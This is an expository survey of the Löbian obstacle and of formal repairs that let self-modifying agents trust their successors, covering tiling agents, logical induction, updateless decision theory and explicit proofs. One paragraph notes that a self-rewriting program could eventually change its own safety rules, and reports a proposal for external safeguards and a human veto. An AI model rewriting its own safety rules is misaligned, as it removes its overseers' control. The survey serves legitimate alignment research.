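For learned systems, the obstacle matters mainly when developers add a proof requirement. A checker that requires a separate proof for each proposed change avoids this obstacle, unless the change is a new prover whose future results the system will accept without seeing the proofs.

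### The obstacle in two papers of 2026

Moser and colleagues mention the Löbian obstacle only as related work, and accurately describe it as a difficulty in reasoning about successors. Their main theorem instead states that no program that always halts can approve all the updates that are real improvements and no others. To prove it, they construct an update that runs the approval program on the update's own code, then performs badly if approved and well if rejected. The construction uses Kleene's recursion theorem, which lets programs refer to their own code, and doesn't involve provability. A program that rejects everything satisfies the safety half of the requirement, which is to approve only real improvements, so the theorem doesn't imply that a sound agent can't approve a copy of itself. The Löbian obstacle doesn't imply the theorem either.

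Zhang and colleagues correctly state that a consistent formal system can't prove its own soundness, but they go too far in inferring that this forbids "full certification of a structural successor". An agent can certify a successor that uses a suitably weaker theory. It can also certify one that uses the same theory if the successor's safety doesn't depend on its proofs, for instance because a mechanical stop keeps the controller out of state X. PA also proves a great deal about its own proofs, including □A → A for every A it proves, contrary to the paper's claim that Löb's theorem makes "fully formalized self-proof" impossible for consistent systems.

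Zhang and colleagues' proposed program avoids the obstacle by simulating itself for a limited number of steps and modifying itself according to the result. They ask only for approximate trust in a successor over that period. This is consistent with Löb's theorem, but it gives no assurance about what happens after the simulation ends, and the benchmark example shows how much can go wrong then. They don't rely on the program's self-evaluation for safety. Since the program can eventually rewrite any part of its code, including its safety rules, they want the safeguards kept outside the code it can change, with a human veto over modifications.

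## Attempts to restore self-trust

P cannot approve a successor that reasons in T, because T doesn't prove that its own theorems about safety are true. Researchers have tried to get around this by changing P's theory, changing its logic, and replacing proofs with probabilities. Most of these repairs give P limited trust in its successors, though one is inconsistent.

### Trust up to an unknown bound

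The simplest repair is the descending tower, which gives each successor a weaker theory. Every replacement uses up one stage, so the designers have to decide in advance how many replacements they will need.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper on tiling agents includes a construction called parametric polymorphism, in which all generations use the same theory. It counts the stages with a number whose value the theory leaves open. In a simple version, we add a constant κ to the language of PA and adopt the following axiom for every formula A(κ):

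κ > 0 → (□A(κ) → A(κ − 1))

The box means provability in T_κ, the enlarged theory that includes the new axioms. T_κ can therefore infer A from "A is provable", but κ drops by one each time.

Let Safe(b, n) mean that the controller doesn't enter state X in the n steps after b. P and P′ each perform an action b only if T_κ proves Safe(b, κ). Suppose that building P′ takes one step, during which the controller stays out of state X, and that P′ then performs some action b.

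| Line | T_κ proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P′ performs b → □Safe(b, κ) | code of P′ |
| 2 | κ > 0 → (□Safe(b, κ) → Safe(b, κ − 1)) | new axiom |
| 3 | (κ > 0 and P′ performs b) → Safe(b, κ − 1) | lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | Safe(build P′, κ) | line 3 and the one safe step before it |

If κ is 0, line 4 holds because it covers no steps. P can therefore build P′, and P′ can approve its own successor by the same proof.

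The new axioms are true for every value of κ, even though they look dangerously close to a claim that T_κ is sound. If κ is 0, they hold trivially. If all of T_κ's axioms are true when κ is n, then so are all its theorems, and this is what the new axioms require when κ is n + 1. So if T_κ proves Safe(b, κ), then Safe(b, n) is true for every n, and the controller never enters state X.

P can't reach that conclusion, because T_κ doesn't prove that κ is greater than 0. Setting κ to 0 also shows that PA proves every sentence of ordinary arithmetic that T_κ proves. If an assistant reports that T_κ proves Safe(*a*), which doesn't contain κ, P still can't infer Safe(*a*) unless PA proves it.

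The construction also handles some goals badly. Let E be "the job eventually gets done". If P′ has a proof of E, P can derive only κ > 0 → E. Suppose the designers accept κ > 0 → E as good enough for every generation. If P′ proves that, P can derive only κ > 1 → E, which is weaker than what they accepted. The countdown returns because each further generation adds one to the bound.

### A version for a working proof assistant

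In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) carry out a similar construction in the proof assistant HOL4. HOL stands for higher-order logic, which can quantify over functions and sets as well as individual objects. They work with two copies of HOL, an "inner" one that they formalise and an "outer" one in which they reason about the inner one.

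An earlier theorem established that whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model of inner HOL. Deriving "if inner HOL proves A, then A" from this in outer HOL requires the further premises that a model of inner HOL exists and that A means the same thing in that model as it does outside.

Outer HOL can't prove that such a model exists, because that would prove its own consistency. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore assume a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an uncountable size that can't be reached by taking all subsets of a smaller set or by combining fewer than that many smaller sets. Kumar had already shown how to build a model of HOL from a model of set theory. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the new work builds the model of set theory from the simpler assumption that the cardinal exists.

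About 1,800 lines of program code handle the meaning of A. Given a particular sentence, the program builds a suitable model and proves that the inner sentence is true in it exactly when the outer one holds. This works even for false sentences, and the resulting theorem then implies that they can't be proved in inner HOL.

Fallenstein and Kumar apply this to an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself with a new version. If the replacement mechanism can never change, one use of reflection is enough. The system requires a proof that the new version is safe until the next replacement, and checks that the mechanism hasn't changed. If updates may change the mechanism too, the new version needs its own reflection principle, and the assumption of one inaccessible cardinal doesn't provide it. Outer HOL uses that assumption to justify proofs in inner HOL, but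 those proofs can't use the assumption.

The solution is to count cardinals and updates together. Let LCA(t) be the assumption that there are t nested inaccessible cardinals, and let Safe(t, v) mean that version v and the updates it permits behave safely for t updates. Fallenstein and Kumar prove the following principle:

If HOL proves "for all t, LCA(t) → Safe(t, v)", then for all t, LCA(t + 1) → Safe(t, v).

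The first version accepts an update v only with a proof of the quoted statement. To show that the first version is safe for t + 1 updates, it is enough to show that every v it accepts is safe for t updates. This follows from LCA(t + 1) by the principle. The first version therefore meets the condition it imposes on its updates, and every later version can too.

Someone still has to assume LCA(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar note that this holds in a model built from a Mahlo cardinal, a much larger kind of cardinal. Set theorists often study Mahlo cardinals, but the usual axioms of set theory don't prove that they exist, so assuming one is a strong requirement for a claim about a file.

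### The procrastination paradox

Another approach is to look for an infinite sequence of theories in which each proves the next one sound. Löb's theorem doesn't rule out such a sequence, because no theory has to prove its own soundness, but the procrastination paradox reveals a problem with this approach.

Imagine one agent for each time step 1, 2, 3 and so on. Their task is to make sure that somebody presses a button, and it doesn't matter when. Agent i reasons in the theory T_i and leaves the button alone if T_i proves that a later agent will press it. Otherwise agent i presses it. (As with the original FairBot, we let each agent search through infinitely many proofs.)

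Suppose T_i proves that T_{i+1} is sound. Agent i can then argue that agent i+1 will either press the button or have a proof that a later agent will, and that any such proof is correct. Either way, some agent after i will press the button, so agent i doesn't press it. Every agent can make the same argument, so the button is never pressed.

Each T_i therefore proves a false sentence. *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reports a general theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. If each theory in an infinite series of extensions of PA proves the next one sound, then all the theories have only nonstandard models. In such a model, an agent presses the button, but at an infinite time step that never arrives.

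A deadline removes the problem. The last agent has no successors, so if its theory is sound, it finds no proof that a later agent will press the button, and it presses the button itself. Parametric polymorphism also avoids the paradox, because each agent can prove only that a later agent presses the button *if* κ is greater than 0. This conditional result doesn't satisfy the rule, so the agent presses the button.

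The paradox arises when each theory proves the next one sound, but not when it proves only that the next one is consistent. Fallenstein constructed an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each proves the next one consistent. Since a consistent theory proves no false Π1 sentence, agents using these theories could accept each other's proofs that a controller never enters state X, with no limit on the number of generations. They couldn't accept a proof that somebody will eventually press the button, so when agents hand over their work indefinitely, it is easier to guarantee that they avoid a bad state than that they complete a task.

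Giving up formal proofs doesn't automatically solve the problem. The post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* reconstructs it for agents that choose by expected outcomes. These agents consult an idealised oracle that answers questions about what programs will probably output, including programs that consult the oracle. An agent presses the button only if the oracle rules out a later press. If the oracle always predicts a later press, no agent ever presses the button, and no finite stretch of the agents' behaviour refutes the prediction.

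### Provable sentences that are only "assertible"

Weaver leaves P's theory mostly alone and adds a new predicate, As(A), for "A is assertible". A sentence is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for it, by any means and not just by a proof in one fixed theory. The predicate also applies to sentences that contain it. Its axioms are:

- As(A ∧ B) ↔ As(A) ∧ As(B)
- As(A ∨ B) ↔ As(A) ∨ As(B)
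- As(for every n, A(n)) ↔ for every n, As(A(n))
- (for some n, As(A(n))) → As(for some n, A(n))
- As(A → B) → (As(A) → As(B))
- A → As(A)

The last one, called capture, reflects the idea that anyone who has a justification can recognise it as one. Weaver uses intuitionistic logic for sentences with the new predicate, so As(A) ∨ ¬As(A) is not an axiom.

Let W be the theory that adds these axioms to a base theory such as PA, extends induction to the new language, and has one further axiom stating that all the others are assertible. W proves, by the usual induction on the lines of a proof, that every theorem of W is assertible. The last axiom gives the assertibility of the other axioms, and capture gives the assertibility of the last axiom itself. The axiom for → shows that each step of reasoning preserves assertibility.

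W also proves that its own consistency is assertible. For each n, W can prove that "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in W" is provable, by the argument against the third of Weaver's cases in the previous section. Each of these sentences is therefore assertible, and by the axiom for "every", so is the statement that no n codes such a proof.

W can't go on to prove that it is consistent, because it has no axiom As(A) → A. Adding one would give "if W proves A, then A" for every A, and Löb's argument would make the theory inconsistent. Weaver shows the danger directly with a sentence L that W proves equivalent to ¬As(L):

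1. If L holds, then ¬As(L) holds, and capture gives As(L). This is a contradiction, so W proves ¬L.
2. With the axiom As(L) → L, W could infer ¬As(L) from ¬L.
3. ¬As(L) is equivalent to L, so W would prove both L and ¬L.

Without the extra axiom, the derivation stops at ¬L. Weaver's explanation is that accepting As(A) → A would mean endorsing all justifications at once, including those that rely on this principle.

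P can still use W if P's designers change its rule for acting, so that whenever a proof of A permits an action, a proof of As(A), the claim that A is assertible, permits it too. P may then act on an assistant's report that W proves Safe(*a*). The new rule also solves the two cases in which accepting "Safe(*a*) is provable" didn't help. If every A(n) is provable, then "for every n, A(n)" is assertible, and A ∨ □A implies that A is assertible.

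Weaver proves that the rule is safe for claims about arithmetic if the base theory is sound. In that case, for any false arithmetical sentence A, W proves none of A, As(A), As(As(A)), and so on. A consistent base theory isn't enough. If the base theory is PA plus "PA is inconsistent", W proves As(0 = 1), and the rule permits P to do anything.

The axioms also place very little restriction on what "assertible" means. Weaver points out that any model of the base theory becomes a model of W if every sentence counts as assertible. So W can't prove that 0 = 1 isn't assertible, and any arithmetical sentence it proves is already provable in the base theory. The trust comes from the rule for acting, which the designers have to justify.

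Weaver first suggests letting successors prove theorems but not act, which reduces them to assistants. His second suggestion lets them act, and uses infinitely many constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, where κᵢ = κᵢ₊₁ + 1 for every i. Agent i may act once it has proved that its action makes success assertible κᵢ times over, meaning that As appears κᵢ times in front of "the goal is achieved". If the second agent acts on such a proof, the first agent can prove that the result is assertible, which adds one more As. The total is then κ₂ + 1, which equals the κ₁ that the first agent needs, provided it can also prove that the second agent will take some action.

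Any finite set of these equations has a solution in ordinary numbers, but κ₁ would have to be infinite to satisfy all of them. Weaver acknowledges that the solution is nonstandard and doubts that the problem, as posed, has a standard one.

This second proposal also allows procrastination. Suppose each agent can only build the next agent, and does so once it has the required proof. Let D be the claim that every agent has such a proof. If D is provable, each agent can prove that its successor will act, and so obtain the proof it needs. The theory can carry out this argument, so it proves □D → D, and by Löb's theorem it proves D. Every agent therefore builds the next, and none does the job.

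### Weaker axioms for knowledge and belief

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, starts from modal logics in which KA means "the agent knows A" and BA means "the agent believes A". The standard logics of knowledge include KA → A (what an agent knows is true) and imply KA → KKA (an agent knows what it knows). The standard logic of belief includes BA → BBA and a consistency principle, which rules out believing both A and ¬A. If agents can also consider self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem becomes derivable for K and B, and these logics become inconsistent.

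Ahrenbach removes KA → KKA and BA → BBA. He keeps the axioms that knowledge is true and belief is consistent, along with Distribution for both operators and Necessitation. His first system adds that an agent believes A only if it doesn't believe that it fails to know A. His second system weakens this condition slightly, requiring only that the agent doesn't *know* that it fails to know A. Löb's theorem is not derivable in either system, and Ahrenbach gives a diagram in which it fails for belief.

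This test is too weak, because KA → A and Necessitation conflict even without Löb's theorem. A sentence S equivalent to ¬KS leads to a contradiction, by the same derivation that showed no provability predicate with Necessitation can satisfy □A → A. The conflict doesn't appear in Ahrenbach's diagrams because none of them can contain a sentence like S.

Feferman's provability predicate shows that an agent can have consistent beliefs about self-referential sentences and be certain that those beliefs are consistent, as long as it sometimes believes something without believing that it believes it. It still can't believe that everything it believes is true.

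### Arithmetic without multiplication

Dan Willard instead weakened the arithmetic itself, beginning in the early 1990s. His theories prove their own consistency in a fairly ordinary sense of "proof". Some of them also prove every Π1 sentence that PA proves.

These theories can express that z is the product of x and y, and they can compute particular products, but they don't prove that every two numbers have a product. Some versions prove that every two numbers have a sum, but these prove their own consistency only for semantic tableaux, a proof method that breaks a sentence into its parts and can't use lemmas as shortcuts.

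The growth of numbers matters because proofs are coded as numbers. In Löb's argument, T must prove that whenever certain proofs exist, a longer proof built from them exists too. The code of the longer proof can be far larger than the codes of its parts. If T can't prove that such large numbers always exist, it can't prove the general laws Distribution and Internal necessitation, and the argument fails.

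The proof of consistency is also less impressive than it sounds, because the theory only cites an axiom that asserts its consistency. Willard uses the diagonal lemma to write this axiom, which amounts to "no contradiction follows from these axioms, including this one". Adding the same axiom to PA would make PA inconsistent. The substantial result is Willard's proof, in a stronger theory, that his weak theories remain consistent when the axiom is added.

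An agent that reasons in such a theory can no longer prove some simple facts about programs. A program that runs a loop n times and, on each pass, runs another loop n times takes about n² steps. A theory that doesn't prove that n² exists for every n can't prove that this program halts for every n. The theory also still can't prove its own soundness, that is, □A → A for every sentence A. Even trust in Π1 safety claims doesn't follow from consistency in the usual way. The usual derivation needs "if the controller enters state X, then the theory proves that it does", and that proof may be too long for the theory to prove that it exists.

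### Probabilities about probabilities

Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to probabilistic reasoning. That year, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz showed that an assignment of probabilities to sentences can be almost entirely accurate about itself.

The language has a symbol Pr for the assignment's own probabilities. The reflection scheme requires that for every sentence A and all rational numbers a and b:

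If a < Pr(A) < b, then the sentence "a < Pr(A) < b" has probability 1.

Christiano and his co-authors proved that, for any consistent theory, some coherent assignment satisfies this scheme and gives the theory's axioms probability 1. They used a fixed-point theorem from topology, which shows that the assignment exists but doesn't provide a way to compute it.

A self-referential sentence shows how the scheme avoids paradox. Let G be equivalent to "Pr(G) < 1". If the probability of G were less than 1, the scheme would give "Pr(G) < 1" probability 1, and G would then have probability 1. So G has probability 1. The assignment therefore also gives probability 1 to "Pr(G) < 1", which is false. But because the true value of Pr(G) lies strictly between 0.99 and, say, 2, the scheme also gives probability 1 to "Pr(G) > 0.99". The same holds for 0.999 and so on, so the assignment's error about Pr(G)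 is smaller than any positive number one can name.

No ordinary number is less than 1 but greater than 0.99, 0.999 and so on, so these statements are all true together only in nonstandard models. The assignment also can't give probability 1 to the scheme it satisfies. It gives probability 1 to "Pr(G) < 1". If the scheme held for Pr, then "Pr(G) < 1" would have probability 1 under Pr, and so would G, which contradicts Pr(G) < 1. So if the assignment also gives probability 1 to the claim that provably equivalent sentences have the same probability, it gives probability 0 to the scheme.

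### Logical induction

*Logical Induction*, a 2016 paper by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, gives an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences before anyone has proved or refuted them, and revises those probabilities day by day. The algorithm can be run, but far too slowly to be useful.

The usual justification of probability theory is that a bookmaker could make a guaranteed profit from anyone whose probabilities break its laws. As Demski and colleagues explain, this argument assumes that the bookmaker works out all the logical consequences of the person's beliefs, which no real reasoner can do. Logical induction requires only that, if we treat the probabilities as prices of bets on sentences, no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

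An algorithm that meets this requirement, with PA as its underlying theory, learns to expect that PA has no proof of a contradiction even at lengths it could never check. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability it assigns on day n to PA having no such proof with at most f(n) symbols approaches 1. But the probability it assigns to Con(PA), which covers proofs of every length, approaches a value strictly between 0 and 1, as it does for every sentence that PA neither proves nor refutes.

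The algorithm also comes to trust its later probabilities. Today's probability for a sentence approaches today's expectation of its probability on a later day. Conditional on that later probability being above some value p, today's probability for the sentence is roughly p or more. The exact statement uses a gradual threshold instead of a sharp one, because the sharp version can fail for self-referential sentences. This resembles line 2 of the argument for approving P′, with "P′ will assign it a high probability" in place of "P′ will prove it".

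All these guarantees hold in the limit and don't specify a day by which the errors become small. They also don't apply to actions. P would need an argument that its successor's decisions and beliefs are both good.

### Trust in later decisions

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues study decisions directly. Their agent has a policy, which assigns an action to each possible observation. Some actions are self-modifying, meaning they fix what the agent will do after certain other observations. Each self-modifying action has an ordinary counterpart that looks the same from outside but leaves the policy unchanged. For example, a robot might only pretend to work on its circuits with a soldering iron. The agent trusts its other decisions if it never strictly prefers a self-modifying action to all the ordinary ones.

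The agents follow updateless decision theory (UDT), proposed by Wei Dai. A UDT agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before making its observation. The later version, UDT 1.1, chooses the whole policy at once. A tiling theorem for UDT 1.1 follows almost immediately. If expected utility depends only on outward behaviour, any self-modifying policy is exactly as good as an ordinary policy that behaves the same way, so the agent has no reason to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because an agent that settles everything in advance never has to trust a decision it can't predict.

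The original version, UDT 1.0, chooses one action at a time, so each choice depends on its other decisions and it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets which, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it presses red, even though pressing green both times would pay more. This agent would have good reason to modify itself, so a tiling theorem has to exclude cases like this one.

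The main theorem states that UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action if five assumptions hold:

| Assumption | Content |
|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | A self-modifying action changes the response to exactly one other observation, and the new response isn't self-modifying. |
| Fine-Grained Fairness | Forcing a later action is worth the same as performing the harmless twin when the agent would take that later action anyway. |
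| Faith in Joint Argmax | Leaving the later action to a calculation of the best pair of actions is worth at least as much as naming the best pair now. |
| Action Coordination | The agent is certain that the best later action on its own is also the one that belongs to the best pair. |
| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent is certain that it always takes the action with the highest expected utility, without necessarily knowing which action that is. |

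The proof starts with any self-modifying action. By fairness, this action is worth the same as its harmless twin together with the later action that the self-modification forces, and that pair is worth no more than the best pair available. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the agent does at least as well if it leaves the later action to the joint argmax calculation. By Action Coordination, this calculation gives the same result as the later decision made on its own, and the agent knows it will decide that way. So some ordinary action now, followed by whatever the agent later decides, is worth at least as much as the self-modifying action.

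The agent doesn't have to predict its later action, so the theorem allows for Vingean reflection. But the proof relies heavily on Faith in Joint Argmax. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and think it almost violates the idea that a successor's decisions are unpredictable. The proof also uses expectations about expectations, which a probability assignment can't handle without something like the 2013 reflection scheme. Demski and colleagues call the restrictions on self-modification "obviously severe".

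The expected utilities in the theorem come from the agent's own beliefs, which may be wrong. The theorem therefore implies that the agent will keep its way of deciding even if its information is poor. For example, if P greatly underestimates the danger of an action, it does not want to change later decisions based on this estimate.

A more realistic version would replace the agent's fixed probabilities with a logical inductor, but this creates two difficulties. UDT relies on the agent's earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. UDT also has to consider every state of information the agent might later be in, and a sentence fully describing such a state is much larger than any the inductor currently assigns a probability to. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modification that deals with the second difficulty. Demski and colleagues conjecture that some further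 conditions would yield a tiling theorem.

A subsequent paper, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes the strongest assumption by letting the agent undervalue its later choice by some amount ε. The error enters the proof once and stays the same size, so a self-modifying action can look better than every ordinary action by at most ε. This isn't yet tiling, because an agent that maximises expected utility will modify itself for even a small apparent advantage.

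### What the repaired agents assert

| Repair | What the agent can assert | About which theory or reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Descending tower | soundness | its successor's weaker theory |
| Parametric polymorphism | soundness with κ lowered by one, if κ > 0 | its own theory |
| Fallenstein and Kumar | soundness, given t + 1 inaccessible cardinals | HOL with t inaccessible cardinals |
| Weaver's predicate | every theorem is assertible, and so is consistency | its own theory |
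| Ahrenbach's logics | knowledge is true and beliefs are consistent, but the first claim is contradictory given self-reference | its own knowledge and beliefs |
| Willard's arithmetics | consistency, for restricted kinds of proof | its own weak theory |
| 2013 reflection scheme | its own probabilities, to within any positive error | its own probability assignment |
| Logical induction | in the limit, no contradiction up to any computable length, and trust in later probabilities | its underlying theory, and its own later beliefs |
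| *Understanding Trust* | no expected gain from changing a later decision | its own decision procedure, judged by its own beliefs |

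## Holding a proof compared with knowing that one exists

The repairs in the previous section are meant to let an agent infer A, or something close to it, from "A is provable". An agent that has an actual proof of A doesn't need them. Within PA, it can justify relying on any particular PA proof, though not on all of them at once.

### One proof at a time

Let n:A mean "the number n codes a proof of A in PA". For every particular number n and every sentence A,

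PA proves n:A → A.

A finite calculation settles whether n codes a proof of A, so there are two cases:

- If n codes a proof of A, then PA proves A, and therefore also the conditional.
- If n doesn't code a proof of A, then PA proves this by carrying out the calculation, and a conditional with a false antecedent is true.

None of this requires PA to be sound, or even consistent. In *Non-Compact Proofs*, Artemov (2025) calls the principle explicit reflection and credits it to Gödel, who noticed it in 1938 in work not published until 1995.

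Since □A means "there is a number n such that n:A", local reflection, □A → A, is logically equivalent to "for every n, n:A → A". PA proves this conditional for each particular n, but by Löb's theorem it proves the general statement only if it proves A.

The two-case argument fails for an unspecified n. If n is a particular number that codes a proof of A, we can copy out the lines of that proof. But the box contains an existential quantifier, so it tells us only that some number codes a proof, which gives us no lines to copy. In PA we can infer that A is provable, but getting from there to A requires the conditional we are trying to prove. The conditionals for 0, 1, 2 and so on also don't cover the infinite "proofs" in non-standard models.

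PA can even prove that each of the particular conditionals is provable, as Gadsby (2025) notes in *Properties of Selector Proofs*. For this claim, PA only has to show in the first case that A is provable, which it can do for an unspecified n. PA would need uniform reflection to conclude that all the conditionals hold.

A proof that A is provable is weaker than a proof of A. Suppose n codes a proof in PA of □A, the statement that PA proves A. If PA is Σ1-sound, □A is true, so PA proves A and therefore also n:□A → A. Nogina showed that PA proves this conditional for every n and A, but the argument depends on Σ1-soundness. Gadsby shows that PA can't prove that all these conditionals are provable, even when A is fixed as 0 = 1.

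### The logic of proofs

In the 1990s Sergei Artemov developed the logic of proofs (LP), which replaces the box with names for proofs, called terms. The formula t:A means "t is a proof of A". *On Logic of Formal Provability and Explicit Proofs* (2014) gives these axioms, in addition to those of propositional logic:

| Axiom | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Application | s:(A → B) → (t:A → (s·t):B) | s·t combines a proof of A → B with a proof of A |
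| Proof checker | t:A → !t:(t:A) | !t proves that t is a proof of A |
| Sum | s:A → (s + t):A and t:A → (s + t):A | s + t proves whatever s or t proves |
| Explicit reflection | t:A → A | whatever t proves holds |

A term can contain variables, which stand for arbitrary proofs, and constants, which name proofs of the axioms. *A Logic of Interactive Proofs* (2012) interprets "!" as a proof-checking program that takes a proof t of A and produces a proof that t proves A. The sum s + t provides a kind of choice, because it can be used without knowing which of the two proofs is relevant. Interpreting sum in arithmetic requires letting one proof have several conclusions.

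When the terms name actual proofs in PA, each axiom becomes a theorem of PA. The two-case argument shows this for explicit reflection. *Provability Interpretation of Propositional and Modal Logics* reports Artemov's theorem that LP proves a formula exactly when it is true under every such interpretation. With explicit proofs, the principles PA can always prove are the same as those that are always true, whereas with the box they differ (GL and GLS, respectively).

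LP can also keep a form of Necessitation. In GLS, boxing □⊥ → ⊥ leads to a contradiction, because the boxed formula means that PA proves its own consistency, which is false. The corresponding LP formula, c:(t:⊥ → ⊥), means only that c proves that if the particular proof t proves ⊥, then ⊥ holds. PA has such a proof c for every t.

### Naming the proofs in S4

S4, the modal logic in which Gödel read the box as "is provable", proves (□p ∨ □q) → □(p ∨ q). In LP we can derive a version of this theorem that names the proofs. Let a and b be constants for proofs of the two tautologies in lines 1 and 4.

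| Line | LP proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a:(p → (p ∨ q)) | constant for an axiom |
| 2 | x:p → (a·x):(p ∨ q) | line 1, Application |
| 3 | x:p → (a·x + b·y):(p ∨ q) | line 2, Sum |
| 4 | b:(q → (p ∨ q)) | constant for an axiom |
| 5 | y:q → (b·y):(p ∨ q) | line 4, Application |
| 6 | y:q → (a·x + b·y):(p ∨ q) | line 5, Sum |
| 7 | (x:p ∨ y:q) → (a·x + b·y):(p ∨ q) | lines 3 and 6 |

If P has two proofs x and y, but knows only that x proves p or y proves q, line 7 shows how P can construct a proof of p ∨ q.

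Artemov's realisation theorem states that we can replace the boxes in any theorem of S4 with terms so that the result is a theorem of LP. *Self-referentiality in Justification Logic* (2019) points out that most replacements don't work, but that a proof of the realisation theorem provides an algorithm for finding one that does. Conversely, replacing all the terms in a theorem of LP with boxes gives a theorem of S4.

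This resolves the difficulty with Gödel's 1933 reading. The box in S4 can't mean "there is a proof in PA", but every theorem of S4 becomes true of PA once we name suitable proofs. Intuitionistic logic translates into S4, so it can also be interpreted in terms of actual proofs in PA, as *An Arithmetical Interpretation of Verification and Intuitionistic Knowledge* (2016) explains. But the theorem doesn't restore local reflection. S4's axiom □A → A becomes x:A → A, which applies to a given proof x, not when we know only that A has some proof.

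### What a certificate does for an agent

Suppose an assistant sends P a number n, and P's checker confirms that n encodes a proof of Safe(*a*) in T. P can then perform *a* without any theorem about its own soundness. If the assistant reports only that such a number exists, P needs reflection.

In *On Explicit Reflection in Theorem Proving and Formal Verification*, Artemov (1999) applies this distinction to proof systems that accept new rules of inference. A system V might accept a rule after proving "if the premises are provable in V, then so is the conclusion". If V is PA plus "PA is inconsistent", it proves that 0 = 1 is provable in V, so it would accept the rule "infer 0 = 1 from anything" and become inconsistent. Accepting such rules is harmless exactly when V proves A whenever it proves □A, and a Σ1-sound V can't prove that it has this property.

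Artemov recommends using explicit proofs instead. They require more information than the fact that the premises are provable, but a working system usually has that information. For example, a new rule could come with a program that turns proofs of the premises into a proof of the conclusion. V can run the program and check the resulting proof.

Certificates don't remove the obstacle to building P′. Explicit reflection lets T justify any particular action of P′ once its certificate is available, but P needs a single sentence about all the certificates P′ might find before it can build P′.

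Certificates can also be too long to send or read. Saitou and Noguchi's sentence, which states that it has no proof with a code below N, is one example. Gadsby uses a version that covers every n. Let f be any function that T can prove has a value for every input, and let G(n) be equivalent to "no number up to f(n) codes a proof of G(n)". If T is consistent, it has no proof of G(n) with a code up to f(n), yet one proof of fixed length shows that G(n) is provable for every n. If f grows fast enough, P could have a short proof that a certificate exists for n = 10, even though no computer could store the certificate.

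The theory T plus Con(T) avoids this problem. Each G(n) can be checked mechanically, so the consistency of T is enough to infer G(n) from its provability in T, and the stronger theory has a single proof that G(n) holds for every n. An agent that uses this theory relies on the consistency of T instead of checking a certificate.

A short LP term doesn't solve the problem either, because it can name an enormous proof. Unless P knows that the proof stays within a particular finite fragment of PA, P would have to copy out the whole proof to use the two-case argument.

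Even after P has read and checked a certificate, the axioms might be false or the checker might have a bug. Proving n:A → A does not rule out false axioms, since PA plus "PA is inconsistent" also proves it for each of its own proofs, including the one-line proof of its false axiom. LP assumes that "!" works correctly, but real proof checkers need separate evidence that they do.

### Can PA prove its own consistency after all?

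Artemov has also used explicit proofs to argue that PA proves its own consistency. He first made the argument in *The Provability of Consistency* and developed it in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (Artemov, 2024). He treats consistency as an infinite list of sentences ("0 doesn't code a proof of 0 = 1", "1 doesn't code a proof of 0 = 1", and so on). He considers this list closer to Hilbert's original idea than the single sentence Con(PA).

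A selector proof of a list of sentences F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on consists of a selector and a verifier. The selector is a program s that takes a number n and outputs a proof of F(n) in PA. The verifier is an ordinary PA proof of "for every n, s(n) codes a proof of F(n)". PA then proves each sentence on the list by explicit reflection. Artemov argues that mathematicians use such proofs routinely. For example, textbooks prove the principle of complete induction by explaining how to derive it for any given formula, since no single sentence of PA covers all formulas.

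In the case of consistency, the selector uses the partial truth definitions that PA uses to prove its finite fragments consistent. Given a derivation d in PA, it picks a definition that covers all the formulas in d. It then proves that every line of d is true under this definition and that 0 = 1 isn't, so d doesn't contain 0 = 1.

PA proves that for every d, s(d) codes a proof of "d doesn't code a proof of 0 = 1".

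None of this contradicts Gödel's theorem, because PA still doesn't prove Con(PA). PA would again need uniform reflection to get from the verified claim to Con(PA). Gödel's theorem does exclude some selector proofs of consistency, which Artemov identifies as those where PA can verify that all the selected proofs use axioms from one finite fragment. PA proves uniform reflection for each finite fragment, so such a selector proof would yield Con(PA). The selector for consistency instead needs more and more axioms as the formulas in d become more complex.

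Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, accepts Gödel's theorem and disputes only its usual interpretation. He argues that Con(PA) is too strong because in non-standard models its quantifier also covers infinite "proofs". But PA's inability to exclude such models doesn't change the meaning of Con(PA), which in the standard model is exactly that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1.

### Selectors for inconsistent theories

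A much simpler selector also satisfies the definition. It follows the two cases of Weaver's argument that "n doesn't code a proof of 0 = 1" is provable for every n. If n doesn't code such a proof, the selector writes out the calculation that shows this; otherwise it derives the sentence from 0 = 1. Artemov describes this selector and accepts it as a proof of each of these sentences, but not as a proof of consistency, because it would produce a fake proof if PA were inconsistent. He thinks a consistency proof must also be convincing as informal mathematics.

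Heck (2019), in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, objected that IΣ1, a weaker theory than PA, proves the following claim for every theory T that includes Q:

For every n, T proves that n doesn't code a proof of 0 = 1 in T.

This holds even if T is PA plus the axiom 0 = 1. Heck therefore compares the claim to consistency in Rosser's sense, which some inconsistent theories also have. Artemov (2019) replied that this was a misunderstanding, because he had discussed Rosser's notion only to contrast it with his own proposal.

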